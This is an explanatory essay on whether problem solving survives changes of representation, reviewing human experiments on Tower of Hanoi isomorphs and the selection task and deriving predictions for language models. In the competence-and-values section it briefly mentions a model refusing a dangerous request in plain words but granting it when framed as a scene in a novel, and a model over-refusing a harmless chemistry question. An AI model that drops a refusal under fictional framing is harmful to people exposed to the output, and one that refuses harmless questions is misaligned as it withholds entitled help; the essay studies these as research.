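# Whether AI Competence and Values Survive Changes of Problem Representation

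## What does it mean to state the same problem in a different way?

A representation is the form in which a problem, rule or choice is presented, including its wording, cover story, notation, layout and the way the answer is to be given. One problem can have many representations. For example, 73 × 27 and LXXIII × XXVII are the same multiplication, but the first is much easier to work out. Zhang and Norman (1994) use this pair in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* to illustrate what they call the "representational effect", in which forms with the same underlying structure lead people to behave very differently.

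Psychologists have studied the effect in people since the 1970s, and it now matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A developer who wants to know whether a model can solve planning puzzles, keep to a rule or turn down a dangerous request has to write the test in a particular form. Users then bring the same puzzle, rule or request in forms the developer never tried. If the model's behaviour depends on the form, the developer has learned less from the test than it seemed. Checking for that requires first saying what makes two differently worded problems the same problem, and a toy puzzle is the easiest place to start.

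### The Tower of Hanoi

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas published the Tower of Hanoi in 1883. It has three pegs and a set of disks of different sizes. In the three-disk version, all the disks start on one peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them to another peg. The player may move only the top disk of a stack, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. Seven moves are enough. Other starting and finishing arrangements give variants of the same puzzle.

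The rules fix the order of the disks within a stack, so listing which peg each disk is on fully describes a state. Three disks with three possible pegs each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Most states have three legal moves. The smallest disk can always move to either of the other two pegs, and exactly one more move is possible between those two pegs. When all three disks are on one peg, the other two are empty, so those three states have only two legal moves each. Across all states, there are 24 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 78 legal moves.

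The states and the legal moves between them form the puzzle's problem space. According to VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, a solver need only extract from the instructions an initial state, some operators that turn one state into another, and a test for whether a state is a solution. The rest of the space follows logically from these, although people are often unaware of it and may misjudge the number of states even after solving the puzzle several times. Tests of language models define problems in much the same way. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the Tower as a list of states, actions, transitions, a validity condition and goals, so that every answer can be checked.

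### The same puzzle with monsters

In 1974 the psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon published the first of a series of papers on stories that disguise this puzzle. Three monsters (small, medium and large) hold three globes, and each should end up with a globe of its own size. In the "move" version, the monsters pass globes to one another. In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe and shrinks or enlarges it. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) print the rules of both versions in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*. Lewis and Spoor (1993) match the "change" rules to those of the Tower in *Thinking With a Mouse*.

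| Tower of Hanoi | "Move" version | "Change" version |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Smallest, medium, largest disk | Large, medium, small globe | Large, medium, small monster |
| Peg the disk is on | Monster holding the globe | Size of the monster's globe |
| Left, middle, right peg | Small, medium, large monster | Small, medium, large size |
| Only the top disk of a stack can move | A monster with several globes can pass on only the largest | Of several monsters with globes of one size, only the largest monster can change its globe |
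| No disk goes on a smaller disk | No globe goes to a monster holding a larger globe | No monster gives its globe the size of a larger monster's globe |

Both stories reverse the sizes, so the large globe or the large monster corresponds to the smallest disk. The goal also looks different from the usual one. In Tower terms, the monsters must end with the largest disk on the left peg, the medium disk on the middle peg and the smallest on the right.

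Suppose the smallest disk is on the left peg, the largest in the middle and the medium one on the right. The largest disk belongs on the left, so it is tempting to move it there at once, but this is illegal because the smallest disk is already there. In the "move" version, the same mistake is for the medium monster to hand the small globe to the small monster, who is already holding the large globe. In the "change" version, the mistake is for the small monster to try to shrink its medium globe to small, the size of the large monster's globe.

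One legal move is to take the smallest disk from the left peg and put it on top of the medium disk on the right. In the version where globes change hands, the small monster gives the large globe to the large monster, who is holding the medium one. In the version where globes change size, the large monster enlarges its small globe to large. This is legal even though the medium monster's globe is already large, because only a larger monster's globe could block the change. The move that was illegal before is now legal. After it, the smallest disk goes back to the left, the medium disk goes to the middle, and the smallest disk goes to the right, which completes the puzzle in five moves in every version.

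### Isomorphs

Problems that match in this way are isomorphs. In VanLehn's definition there is a one-to-one correspondence between the states and operators of the two problems, such that whenever an operator connects two states in one problem, the corresponding operator connects the corresponding states in the other. In symbols, write s · m for the state that results from making move m in state s. If φ translates states and ψ translates moves, then

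φ(s · m) = φ(s) · ψ(m),

where neither translation merges two things into one or leaves anything out. For a full isomorph φ must also carry the start and the goal of one problem to those of the other. Brancaccio and Stefanutti (2024), in *Homomorphisms between problem spaces*, study the wider family of mappings that preserve moves in this sense, including those that do merge states.

A solution to one isomorph can therefore be translated into a solution to any other, and the shortest path has the same length in each. Kotovsky and Kushmerick conclude that the shape of the search space cannot explain why people take many times longer to solve some isomorphs than others.

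The match depends on what one counts as a state. Lewis and Spoor point out that the physical Tower has 60 arrangements if the order of disks on a peg counts and forbidden stacks are included, against 27 for the "change" version. The instructions also differ. Zhang and Norman observe that players with real pegs don't need to be told that only the top disk can move, because it blocks the disks below it. The monster stories have to state that rule.

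VanLehn defines isomorphs by their "intended" problem space, the one that people familiar with a puzzle assign to it. A newcomer may construct a different one. For example, one 60-year-old subject mistook a river-crossing puzzle, about three men and a boat that holds 200 pounds, for an arithmetic exercise. Brancaccio and Stefanutti instead compare problems by who can solve them, calling two problems "psychologically equivalent" if anyone able to solve one can solve the other. This equivalence depends on the solver, so only experiments can establish it, whereas formal identity can be proved on paper.

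### Invariance

Invariance is the corresponding property of a solver's answers. Let x be a problem in some form, f(x) the solver's answer to it, and g a rewriting that changes only the representation. The solver is invariant under g if, for every problem x,

f(g(x)) = f(x).

The equals sign has to allow for differences in how the answer is written. If g turns disks into monsters, the answer has to refer to monsters too, and if g shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question, the correct letter may change from B to D. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the condition to agents built on language models, therefore requires equivalent solutions, not identical text.

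A model can be invariant without being right. For example, a model that answers "no" to every question satisfies the equation perfectly. A good model must also change its answer when the content changes, so *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) combines rewritings that should leave a verdict unchanged with others, such as adding a negation, that should change it. A tester can catch a violation of invariance without knowing the right answer, so the method suits moral questions, which have no answer key. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it to compare the outputs of related runs when the correct output is unknown or impractical to obtain. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Chen.

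When f is a language model, x is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. The model computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the sequence and repeats. The Tower and the monster stories become very different sequences, with no label marking them as the same puzzle. Even changing the separator between two answer options changes the sequence.

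Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. They then train it on instructions paired with good replies, and reward the replies that human or automated graders prefer. Models learn to refuse in the same way, from harmful requests where the preferred reply is to decline. A model can also act through tool calls, which are structured commands it writes for another program, for example to send a payment. Software around the model runs the command and returns the result as more tokens.

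### Four grades of change

Everything in the equation hangs on g changing *only* the representation. How safe that assumption is depends on how much g changes.

Formatting changes are the mildest way to restate a problem. They include replacing a colon with a dash, relabeling options A to D as 1 to 4, putting a heading in capitals, and reordering the options. Hardly anyone would say that such changes alter the right answer, but there are occasional exceptions. "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option, and capitalization distinguishes "Polish" from "polish".

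Rewording a problem changes its words but keeps its story, so somebody has to judge whether the two versions mean the same thing, and that judgment depends on the task. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* treats "The movie was good" and "The movie was great" as equivalent, which they are if the task is to label a review positive or negative, but may well not be if the task is to predict a star rating. The same difficulty arises with program code. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, warns that supposedly neutral edits can alter a program's behaviour in task-specific ways, and *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) claims only that its edits should preserve behaviour under the notion of equivalence it adopts. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* acknowledges that one of its eight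 transformations does not strictly preserve meaning, and keeps it as a stress test.

A full restatement gives the problem a new cover story or notation. For the Tower of Hanoi, we can still prove that two versions are the same problem by checking all 27 states and 78 moves. This works because the puzzle is well structured, with definite states, legal moves and a goal. Simon (1973) argued that no real boundary separates such problems from ill-structured ones, and that many problems people consider well structured are not. A moral dilemma has no list of states to check, so moving one from a hospital to a lifeboat requires a judgment about which features matter, and a critic may disagree with that judgment. New stories also bring in outside knowledge. In one of Zhang and Norman's versions of the Tower, the objects are cups of coffee, and people follow an unstated rule because a waiter should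 not spill coffee in front of a customer.

The largest change is a new deployment context, meaning the larger task that contains the question, or a new mode of response. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) has models write out a complete Tower solution in one pass, without interacting with the puzzle. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) includes a task that gives an agent an eight-disk Tower and a command line, through which it can inspect the state and apply up to 25 moves at once, within a limit of 20 steps. The shortest solution has 255 moves, so eleven batches are enough. The legal moves are the same in both settings, but the second agent can check the state before it continues, and the command line gives it more ways to behave well or badly than a written answer does.

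The difficulty is worse for choices that involve values. A model may give one reply to a direct question about a disputed policy and another when the question comes up while it is writing a news article. It may explain how a payment works but decline to send one. The audience and stakes differ in these cases, and those differences can justify different responses. Anyone who calls the responses inconsistent has to argue that they do not.

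### Competence and values

From here on, "competence" means what a model can do correctly, measured by its accuracy on tasks with a known answer. "Values" means the priorities a model shows in its judgments, refusals and actions, whether or not it has inner experience.

Restating a problem can affect a model's competence without affecting its values, or the reverse. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi but fails the equivalent puzzle about monsters has failed to keep track of states, and its values were not involved. A model that refuses a dangerous request in plain words but grants it when the user presents it as a scene in a novel had the relevant knowledge both times, and only its willingness to use that knowledge changed. This second pattern is plausible because of how developers train models. If most of the refusals in training came from conversations, a model may have learned to refuse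 requests that look like those conversations, while its skill at the task itself came from a far larger and more varied body of text.

Lapses of competence and lapses of values are easy to confuse in practice. A model may grant a disguised request because it failed to recognise what the request was for, which looks like a lapse of values but is one of competence. Or it may refuse a harmless chemistry question because of one alarming word and lose a mark on a test of knowledge. Contradictions are also harder to judge when they involve values. When a model gives different answers to two versions of the Tower, a checker can tell which one is wrong, but when it refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another, somebody has to decide which response was the mistake, and people disagree about borderline cases.

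## What happened when people were given the same puzzle in different forms?

People take longer to solve the monster puzzle when the globes change size than when they change hands. Hayes and Simon found this in their papers of 1974 to 1977, and Kotovsky and Kushmerick report that the size version takes about twice as long on average. Hayes and Simon's subjects tended to adopt whatever representation the text gave them, so people who read about monsters shrinking and enlarging their globes thought about shrinking and enlarging. They mostly didn't translate the story back into pegs and disks, which would have made the two versions equally hard.

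In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of isomorphs, and the original Tower with its disks and pegs came out easiest. VanLehn reports average times of 1.83 minutes for the easiest version and 29.39 minutes for the hardest, which is a ratio of 16 to 1. (Lewis and Spoor credit a nearly identical pair of times to the 1977 paper, so it isn't entirely clear which experiment produced them.)

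The direction of this result is safe, but I would not lean on its size.

The same "change" puzzle took a control group in the 1985 study 14 minutes on average, but it took Lewis and Spoor's six paper-and-pencil subjects 42. The puzzle's form was the same for both groups, and Lewis and Spoor suspect that the threefold difference arose because the groups were different sorts of people. Times also varied widely among the 20 people who solved the puzzle on Lewis and Spoor's computer. Most finished within 15 minutes, but two took almost the whole hour. In a group of ten, one person who takes 55 minutes instead of 15 raises the average by four minutes. Results from groups this small can establish a very large effect, but they can't give a precise ratio.

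Most of these experiments also measure time or moves, because most people eventually solve the puzzle. They show that the form of a puzzle changes how much work it takes, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it changes what a person can solve.

### Why the monsters are slow

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon traced the difference to working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In their explanation, people first have to learn the rules, and some rules are harder to learn than others. The hardest are in the "change" version, where a globe may not change to the same size as a larger monster's globe. People usually start making moves before they fully understand the rules. They break a rule, take the move back, reread the rule and gradually stop making mistakes.

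Applying a rule also takes effort, even for someone who can recite it. The researchers showed subjects single moves and timed how long they took to judge whether each was legal. In the "move" version, people compared two globes faster when one monster held both than when two monsters held them, apparently because the second case required them to remember one size while looking at the other. In the "change" version, the solver also has to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. VanLehn describes the resulting model as a search through a finer-grained problem space, where one official move takes several mental steps.

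But these differences add too little time per move to explain a gap of many minutes. In every version, people spend most of the session exploring. They move slowly and end this phase as far from the goal as when they began. Then they rush to the solution in the last minute or so, at much the same speed whichever version they have. Nearly all the extra time in a hard version is spent in the exploratory phase.

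The timing of the final moves suggests that people had begun to plan two moves at a time. With five moves left, they typically made a slow move and a quick one, then a slow move and two quick ones. This fits a solver who plans two moves, makes them, plans two more and then makes the obvious last move. The puzzle often requires planning in pairs. For example, to give the medium globe to a medium monster who already holds the large one, the solver must first move the large globe elsewhere. People cannot plan even this far ahead while the rules still fill their working memory.

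Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer program to check that the explanation was coherent. Its working memory holds about five items. The load is the total of the things the solver has to imagine, the places they occupy, the current subgoals, and the rule in use. When the load reaches five, each item has an even chance of dropping out, and that chance rises steeply as the load grows. The rule about where a globe may go takes up four items in the "move" version and five in the "change" version, so in the "change" version that rule alone brings the load to the limit before any monsters are added. Each time the program breaks a rule, it has some chance of compressing that rule to one item, which leaves room for planning.

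The limit of five was chosen to fit the data, and the demand assigned to each rule came largely from counting the clauses in its wording. The program therefore shows that the explanation *could* produce the pattern, but it doesn't rule out others. The psychologist John Anderson, for example, argued that people begin by taking whichever move seems to bring them closer to the goal because this takes little effort compared with planning, whereas Kotovsky and Kushmerick think planning is close to impossible at that stage.

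Reber and Kotovsky (1992), in *Learning and Problem Solving Under a Memory Load*, tested the role of memory more directly. They gave 76 students a puzzle with five balls in five boxes. A ball can leave or enter its box only if the ball immediately to its right is in its box and all the balls further right are out. The solution takes 21 moves. At almost every point only two moves are possible, and one of them undoes the previous move. Anyone who never turned back would therefore solve the puzzle easily, but hardly anyone managed this on the first attempt.

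While they worked, the students heard a letter every three seconds. At each beep, one group wrote down any letter they liked, and the others wrote down the last, second-last or third-last letter they had heard. Each increase in the difficulty of this letter task added about 26 moves to the solution. When the students solved the puzzle again, remembering letters made no measurable difference. Memory load evidently hurts most while people are still learning a puzzle, as the explanation requires. But all the students had the same form of the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show that memory load is why one form is harder than another.

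Between the two attempts, the students wrote down, for someone else's benefit, how the puzzle worked. On a scale from 1 (nothing relevant) to 5 (a complete solution), the median description scored 1.5, and only one student explicitly said that it was a good idea not to undo the previous move. Yet most of the students then solved the puzzle much faster.

### Oranges, rings and coffee cups

If rules take effort to keep in mind, a puzzle should become easier when its objects prevent illegal moves. Zhang and Norman tested this with a story about a waitress in a restaurant. Their puzzle keeps the Tower of Hanoi's three rules but reverses the sizes, so a player may move only the largest object in a place, and only to a place where it will again be the largest.

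With oranges on plates, nothing prevents an illegal move, so players must remember all three rules. Rings on poles, like the disks in the ordinary Tower of Hanoi, physically enforce the rule about which object may leave its place. Full cups of coffee add a second constraint, because putting a small cup on a larger one would cause a spill. The instructions for the cups stated only the rule about moving one object at a time.

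Eighteen students solved all three versions in random order. Before each game, they had to recite the rules twice without a mistake, so ignorance of the rules did not make the oranges version harder.

| Version | Rules to remember | Rules built into the objects | Games in which the smallest object reached its place before the medium one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 0 | 11 of 18 |
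| Rings on poles | 2 | 1 | 10 of 18 |
| Full coffee cups | 1 | 2 | 16 of 18 |

Students were slowest and made the most moves and errors with the oranges, and they were fastest and made the fewest with the cups. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember. Few students could state the rules that the objects enforced, but nobody broke them. The difference between oranges and cups was statistically clear on all three measures, but the difference between rings and cups was not. The experiment therefore supports the idea that building rules into objects helps, but it doesn't show that each additional rule does.

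The last column of the table suggests that the cups did more than save memory. Once either the smallest or the medium object is in place, the puzzle can be finished in three more moves, and students did so in 52 of the 54 games. Getting the smallest object into place first is the better plan to discover, because it leaves a two-object puzzle. Zhang and Norman think the cups made this plan easy to find, since the smallest cup obviously has to go at the bottom. If so, the cups provided a hint that the oranges didn't, even though the problem space was the same.

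In two further experiments, each with 24 students, Zhang and Norman varied the number of rules from one to four. The hardest version took up to ten times as long as the easiest, even after they allowed for the length of the shortest solution. This ratio doesn't isolate the effect of representation, because different sets of rules create different problem spaces, so the versions weren't isomorphs of each other. It is fairer to compare the same rules held in memory and built into objects, and students again did better with the objects. When students had to remember all the rules, four were no harder than three, which fits the memory explanation. Zhang and Norman suggest that people with no memory to spare for planning simply make whatever moves the rules allow, and an extra rule leaves fewer wrong moves to make.

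The results of their last experiment only partly matched their predictions. It used nine isomorphs, each with three rules to memorise, which varied whether size, position or colour represented the parts of the puzzle. In one version, three cylinders sit one above another, and turning the top one from yellow to red corresponds to moving the largest ball from the right to the left. As Zhang and Norman expected, the 36 students did best when position carried the information. But there was no reliable difference between size and colour as ways of ranking the objects. They had expected size to work better because anyone can see which of two things is larger, whereas "red outranks green" is arbitrary. Perhaps a ranking of three colours is so easy to learn that being able to see the ranking doesn't help.

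Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, gave people far more practice. Their 37 participants solved 12 problems in each of three forms: the ordinary Tower, monsters passing globes around, and a puzzle about stripping paint. The monster form was hardest and the Tower easiest, which Gunzelmann and Blessing attribute to how many of the rules a player can infer from the display. The differences persisted with a standard interface and a dozen attempts, but every average time was under 100 seconds, compared with the half hour that made the earlier work famous.

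### Clicking, inflating and imagining

The way people make their moves matters too. Lewis and Spoor put the "change" puzzle on a computer, where 20 students could click to change a globe's size. The program let them make illegal moves and sent them back only when they said they had finished. These students took about half as long as the six who worked on paper.

This comparison is imperfect because the paper group was tiny and, unlike the computer groups, had to think aloud. The computer did not help with the ordinary Tower. Students using it took longer than those on paper and made over 40 moves on average, compared with 10.5. Clicking takes little effort, so people do it a lot. This helped with a puzzle they found hard to imagine, but it wasted effort on one they could nearly solve in their heads.

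An earlier attempt to give people a physical model had failed. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon had built monsters whose globes were balloons, with valves to inflate and deflate them. People using them averaged 19 minutes, no better than the control group's 14. The balloons kept the current sizes visible, so they should have helped if the main difficulty were forgetting the state of the puzzle. Lewis and Spoor conclude that people struggle to imagine what would happen, because everyday objects don't change size on command. Clicking let people find out immediately, unlike adjusting the valves.

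A larger study found that a display helped in some ways but not in others. In *The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie gave 138 students a four-disk Tower and then a five-disk one, with 15 minutes for each. Some moved disks on a screen. Others had a still picture of the starting position and called out their moves to an experimenter. More people finished with the screen, but those who worked mentally used fewer moves and paused longer between them. A second experiment, which the researchers registered in advance and ran with online workers, had broadly the same results.

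More people in the screen group finished the puzzle, but those who finished in the mental group used fewer moves. The move comparison favors the mental group because it leaves out people who never finished. There was also some evidence that people who began by working mentally planned better on the five-disk puzzle. Making a task easier by changing its form can give people less reason to look for a good strategy.

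### Moving is sudden, growing is gradual

Changing the cover story doesn't always affect how people solve a puzzle. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, two groups have to cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. VanLehn reports that several researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals with elves and men, or other pairs of creatures, and saw no measurable change in solution times or patterns of moves. At the time, VanLehn could not say what distinguished these changes from the ones that made a puzzle 16 times harder.

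Évelyne Clément and Jean-François Richard proposed in 1997 that people understand a puzzle through what they already know about the action it describes. As Sander and Richard explain in *Analogy and Transfer* (2005), people can think of a change as all-or-nothing, with an object in one state and then in another, or as a process with stages in between. The Tower of Hanoi needs the all-or-nothing view. In that view, moving a disk splits naturally into leaving one peg and arriving at another. One of the two main rules governs which disk may leave, and the other governs where it may arrive.

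People view moving this way without prompting, but they think of a change in size as growth, which passes through every size in between. They don't think of a globe as "leaving" small and "arriving" at large, so the two rules seem like arbitrary etiquette. The puzzle becomes manageable only when they replace their first view of the action with another. On this account, the elves made no difference because elves cross a river just as missionaries do.

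A 1989 experiment by Kotovsky and Fallside fits this explanation well. Subjects saw three coloured spheres, each inside a square with its diagonals drawn in, and used a joystick and three keys to change how large the spheres looked. Some were told that the square was a frame, and their keys were labelled small, medium and large. Others were told that it was a tunnel, and their keys were labelled far, middle and near. Exactly the same things happened on the screen under both descriptions. People who solved two puzzles under the same description were much better at the second, but those who switched descriptions gained nothing from the first puzzle.

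In one version of the puzzle in the same study, players moved balls between dishes. In another, they swapped the ball on a dish for one of a different size from a reserve dish behind it, so the ball in front "changed size". Practice on the moving versions did not carry over to the swapping one.

Memory load alone doesn't easily explain these failures of transfer, but the two explanations can both be true. What people know about an action may determine which representation they build, and working memory may determine how much effort that representation takes to use. Lewis and Spoor's balloon experiment can't separate the explanations. They attribute the finding that clicking helped and balloons didn't to clicking simply being easier, but Clément and Richard's account would predict the same result, because a balloon visibly passes through every size between small and large, while a click replaces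 one size with another.

### Does solving one form help with the next?

Practice on one form of a puzzle sometimes makes another form much easier. Sander and Richard cite an experiment by Luger and Bauer in which people did much better on the Tower of Hanoi after practice on a puzzle about a tea ceremony that has the same structure. In other experiments, practice helped only when someone explained how the two puzzles were related. VanLehn reports this result for an experiment by Reed, Ernst and Banerji, who gave people two versions of the river-crossing puzzle within half an hour.

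Several studies found that practice on a harder version of a puzzle helped with an easier one more than the reverse. VanLehn explains this by treating skill as a set of separate pieces of know-how. Suppose the hard version needs ten pieces and the easy version needs six of those. Someone who has mastered the hard version already knows everything the easy one requires, while someone who has mastered the easy version still has four pieces to learn.

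This works well when one task contains the other. It's less obvious for isomorphs, because knowing how to check whether a globe may grow doesn't include knowing how to check whether a disk may move. The pattern also doesn't always hold. In Gunzelmann and Blessing's experiment, practice generally made people faster on later forms, but not on the Tower, the easiest of the three. They attributed this to a floor effect, meaning that people were already solving the Tower about as fast as they could.

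Hard practice may also help because people who get stuck in the same way again are reminded of the earlier problem. Gick and McGarry asked people whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. This is impossible, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Gick and McGarry had given people a disguised version of the problem beforehand. Sander and Richard report that it helped only when it was hard enough to cause similar failures.

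Experiments on analogy, in which people read a solved problem and then face a new one, give similar results. In the best-known example, a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. People who have read about an army that splits up to attack a fortress seldom apply the same idea to the tumour unless they receive a hint. A story about converging laser beams helps more, probably because lasers resemble rays more than soldiers do, though both stories have the same structure.

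Superficial similarities between problems can also mislead people. In a study by Brian Ross, students learned to solve a probability problem in which cars were randomly assigned to mechanics, and then met one in which scientists were randomly assigned to computers. The scientists corresponded to the cars, but students treated them like the mechanics. Bassok, Wu and Olseth suspected that this happened because students were thinking about who *gets* what, rather than because scientists and mechanics are both people. They taught people a problem in which golf caddies were assigned to golfers, then replaced the golfers with carts. People did well when the new problem assigned carts to caddies and very badly when it assigned caddies to carts, as if they had assumed that caddies must receive the carts.

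Gunzelmann and Blessing, however, found clear improvement from one isomorph to the next without any hints, although only two of their 37 participants could accurately describe what the puzzles had in common. They think people had picked up general strategies, which is different from recognising that the monster puzzle is equivalent to the Tower of Hanoi. Some of the improvement may also reflect practice with the interface. Getting faster at the next puzzle is therefore poor evidence that someone has seen the equivalence.

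### From puzzles to rules

Nearly all the subjects scored above were students or paid volunteers, working on puzzles with no consequences. The puzzles were designed to require little outside knowledge, which helps isolate the effect of form but makes the results a poor guide to what happens when people have beliefs or interests at stake. Research on reasoning comes a little closer to those conditions. Its standard example is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Wording can also change people's choices between gambles, but the selection task, like the Tower, has a correct answer.

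In the abstract version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back, and leave out the 7.

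In a familiar version, the cards stand for four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 25 and one is 16. The rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, and that the 25-year-old's drink doesn't matter. Drinking beer corresponds to the vowel and being under age to the odd number, so the same two cards are correct. Zhang and Norman list the selection task, along with the Tower, among the problems whose difficulty depends dramatically on their representation.

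The two versions are less clearly the same problem than the versions of the Tower were. The cards match one to one, but in the abstract version people have to test whether a rule is true, while in the bar version they accept the rule and look for who might be breaking it. Someone who does well on the bar version may be good at catching cheats without being any better at logic.

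## What do the human results predict about language models?

The experiments on people suggest six predictions about models, and evidence could contradict any of them.

1. A model's accuracy differs widely between isomorphs of the same puzzle.
2. The gap grows with the number of rules the model must keep track of and apply without help.
3. Outside aids and restatement shrink the gap.
4. Success in one form carries over only partly to another.
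5. A model keeps the representation in the prompt unless something leads it to change.
6. A model may state a rule correctly and still break it where applying it is demanding.

The human experiments mostly measured time, but a model usually gives one answer, so prediction 1 is about accuracy. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before answering, can also work longer on a harder form. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. Prediction 1 is wrong for a model if the differences in accuracy and effort between two forms are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of one prompt.

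The forms also have to be true isomorphs. Physics teachers use the word more loosely. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) counts two problems as isomorphic if they require the same core concepts, since physics problems can often be solved in several ways. A gap in accuracy between two such problems might only mean that one involves harder algebra.

Extra rules can make a puzzle harder in any form, but prediction 2 is that they add more difficulty in an awkward form than in a convenient one. In Kotovsky and Kushmerick's analysis, for example, planning two moves at once magnifies the difference in load between the "change" and "move" versions. A tester therefore has to vary the difficulty of the task separately from the load that its presentation adds. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by stating the quantities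 in arithmetic problems as products, which makes the problems harder without changing the structure of the prompt. Accuracy fell by 16.9 points, but a score meant to track presentational load moved only about 6% as far as it does when the presentation gets worse, so the two kinds of difficulty can apparently be distinguished.

Prediction 3 is also about the gap, so an aid that raises accuracy by ten points in every form wouldn't confirm it. People made fewer illegal moves and finished a puzzle sooner when Kotovsky and Simon showed them all the legal moves at each step. The equivalent for a model is a prompt that lists the legal moves, or software that keeps track of the state. Restating the problem needs no software, and *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the isomorph experiments as a reason to try it on models. The test problems must be hard enough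 that the easy form has room to improve. If it starts at 98%, almost any help will shrink the gap.

Results can easily suggest partial transfer where there is none. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles in each of two forms. It would solve 36% of the puzzles in both forms if its successes in the two were unrelated, and 60% if success carried over completely. A result of 48% could reflect the partial transfer of prediction 4, or just that some puzzles are harder than others in any form. A better test would show the model a worked solution in one form and measure how much this helps it solve the same puzzle in the other form, compared with a worked solution to an unrelated puzzle.

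Prediction 5 concerns how a model solves a problem, so part of the evidence has to come from the reasoning it writes before its answer. If a model reads a problem about monsters and globes and starts writing about pegs and disks without being told to, that counts against the prediction. Writing only about monsters and globes is weaker evidence for the prediction, because the written reasoning may leave out some of what the model did.

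### Knowing a rule and keeping it

The human evidence for prediction 6 comes from a study of the river-crossing puzzle, *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost* (Knowles and Delaney, 2005). Before starting, every participant had to recite all the rules without a mistake and demonstrate each kind of illegal move. Participants could also press a button on the screen to see the rules again at any time. They still made illegal moves, and the study set out to explain why.

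Knowles and Delaney divide the mistake into three stages. An illegal move has to come to mind, the person has to remember to check it, and the check has to work. If the chances of these are g, c and v, the chance of making an illegal move at a given point is

g(1 − cv).

With c and v both at 0.9, 19% of the illegal moves that come to mind are still made. Being able to recite a rule doesn't guarantee a high c or a high v. In one of Knowles and Delaney's conditions, each illegal move that left hobbits outnumbered by orcs blacked out the screen, and the participant had to rate ten words for pleasantness before continuing. This reduced illegal moves, and the improvement lasted after the penalty ended and extended to new puzzles. Knowles and Delaney conclude that the penalty mainly made people more cautious, which in the formula means a higher c.

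A tester can follow the same stages with a model, asking it first to state the rule, then to judge single moves, and finally to solve the whole puzzle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar check on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It first tested whether the models could identify the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, then gave them letter puzzles that used that alphabet. The models mostly passed the first test, so misunderstanding the new order probably didn't cause most of their mistakes on the puzzles.

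### The rival account: common text is easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text will do better with what is common in that text, even on tasks where how common something is should make no difference. They expected higher accuracy on common tasks, on questions whose correct answer is a likely piece of text and, to a lesser extent, on likely inputs.

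"Embers of Autoregression" (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Accuracy also depended on the message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words.

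This account explains effects of representation without appealing to load. Both models were much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The load account predicts that longer lists should be harder to count, but the models did better at counting to 100 than to some smaller, rarer numbers, such as 59, as this account predicts. Neither account explains why the temperature arithmetic also improved when the prompt opened with a generic sentence saying that the task was to return an answer.

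Those models are now old, and reasoning models are less sensitive to frequency. On the original tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on common and rare variants. The difference returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words to be sorted began with the letter i, o1-preview did worse at putting them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

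Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, come closer to isolating frequency. They reworded school maths problems using more common and rarer words, and kept only the versions that three human annotators agreed had the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.54% of the problems in common words and 63.55% in rare ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed similar gaps. But the researchers produced the rewordings by asking for "more common, simpler words" and "less common, more complex words", so the rare versions may also have been harder to follow. None of the three models was a reasoning model.

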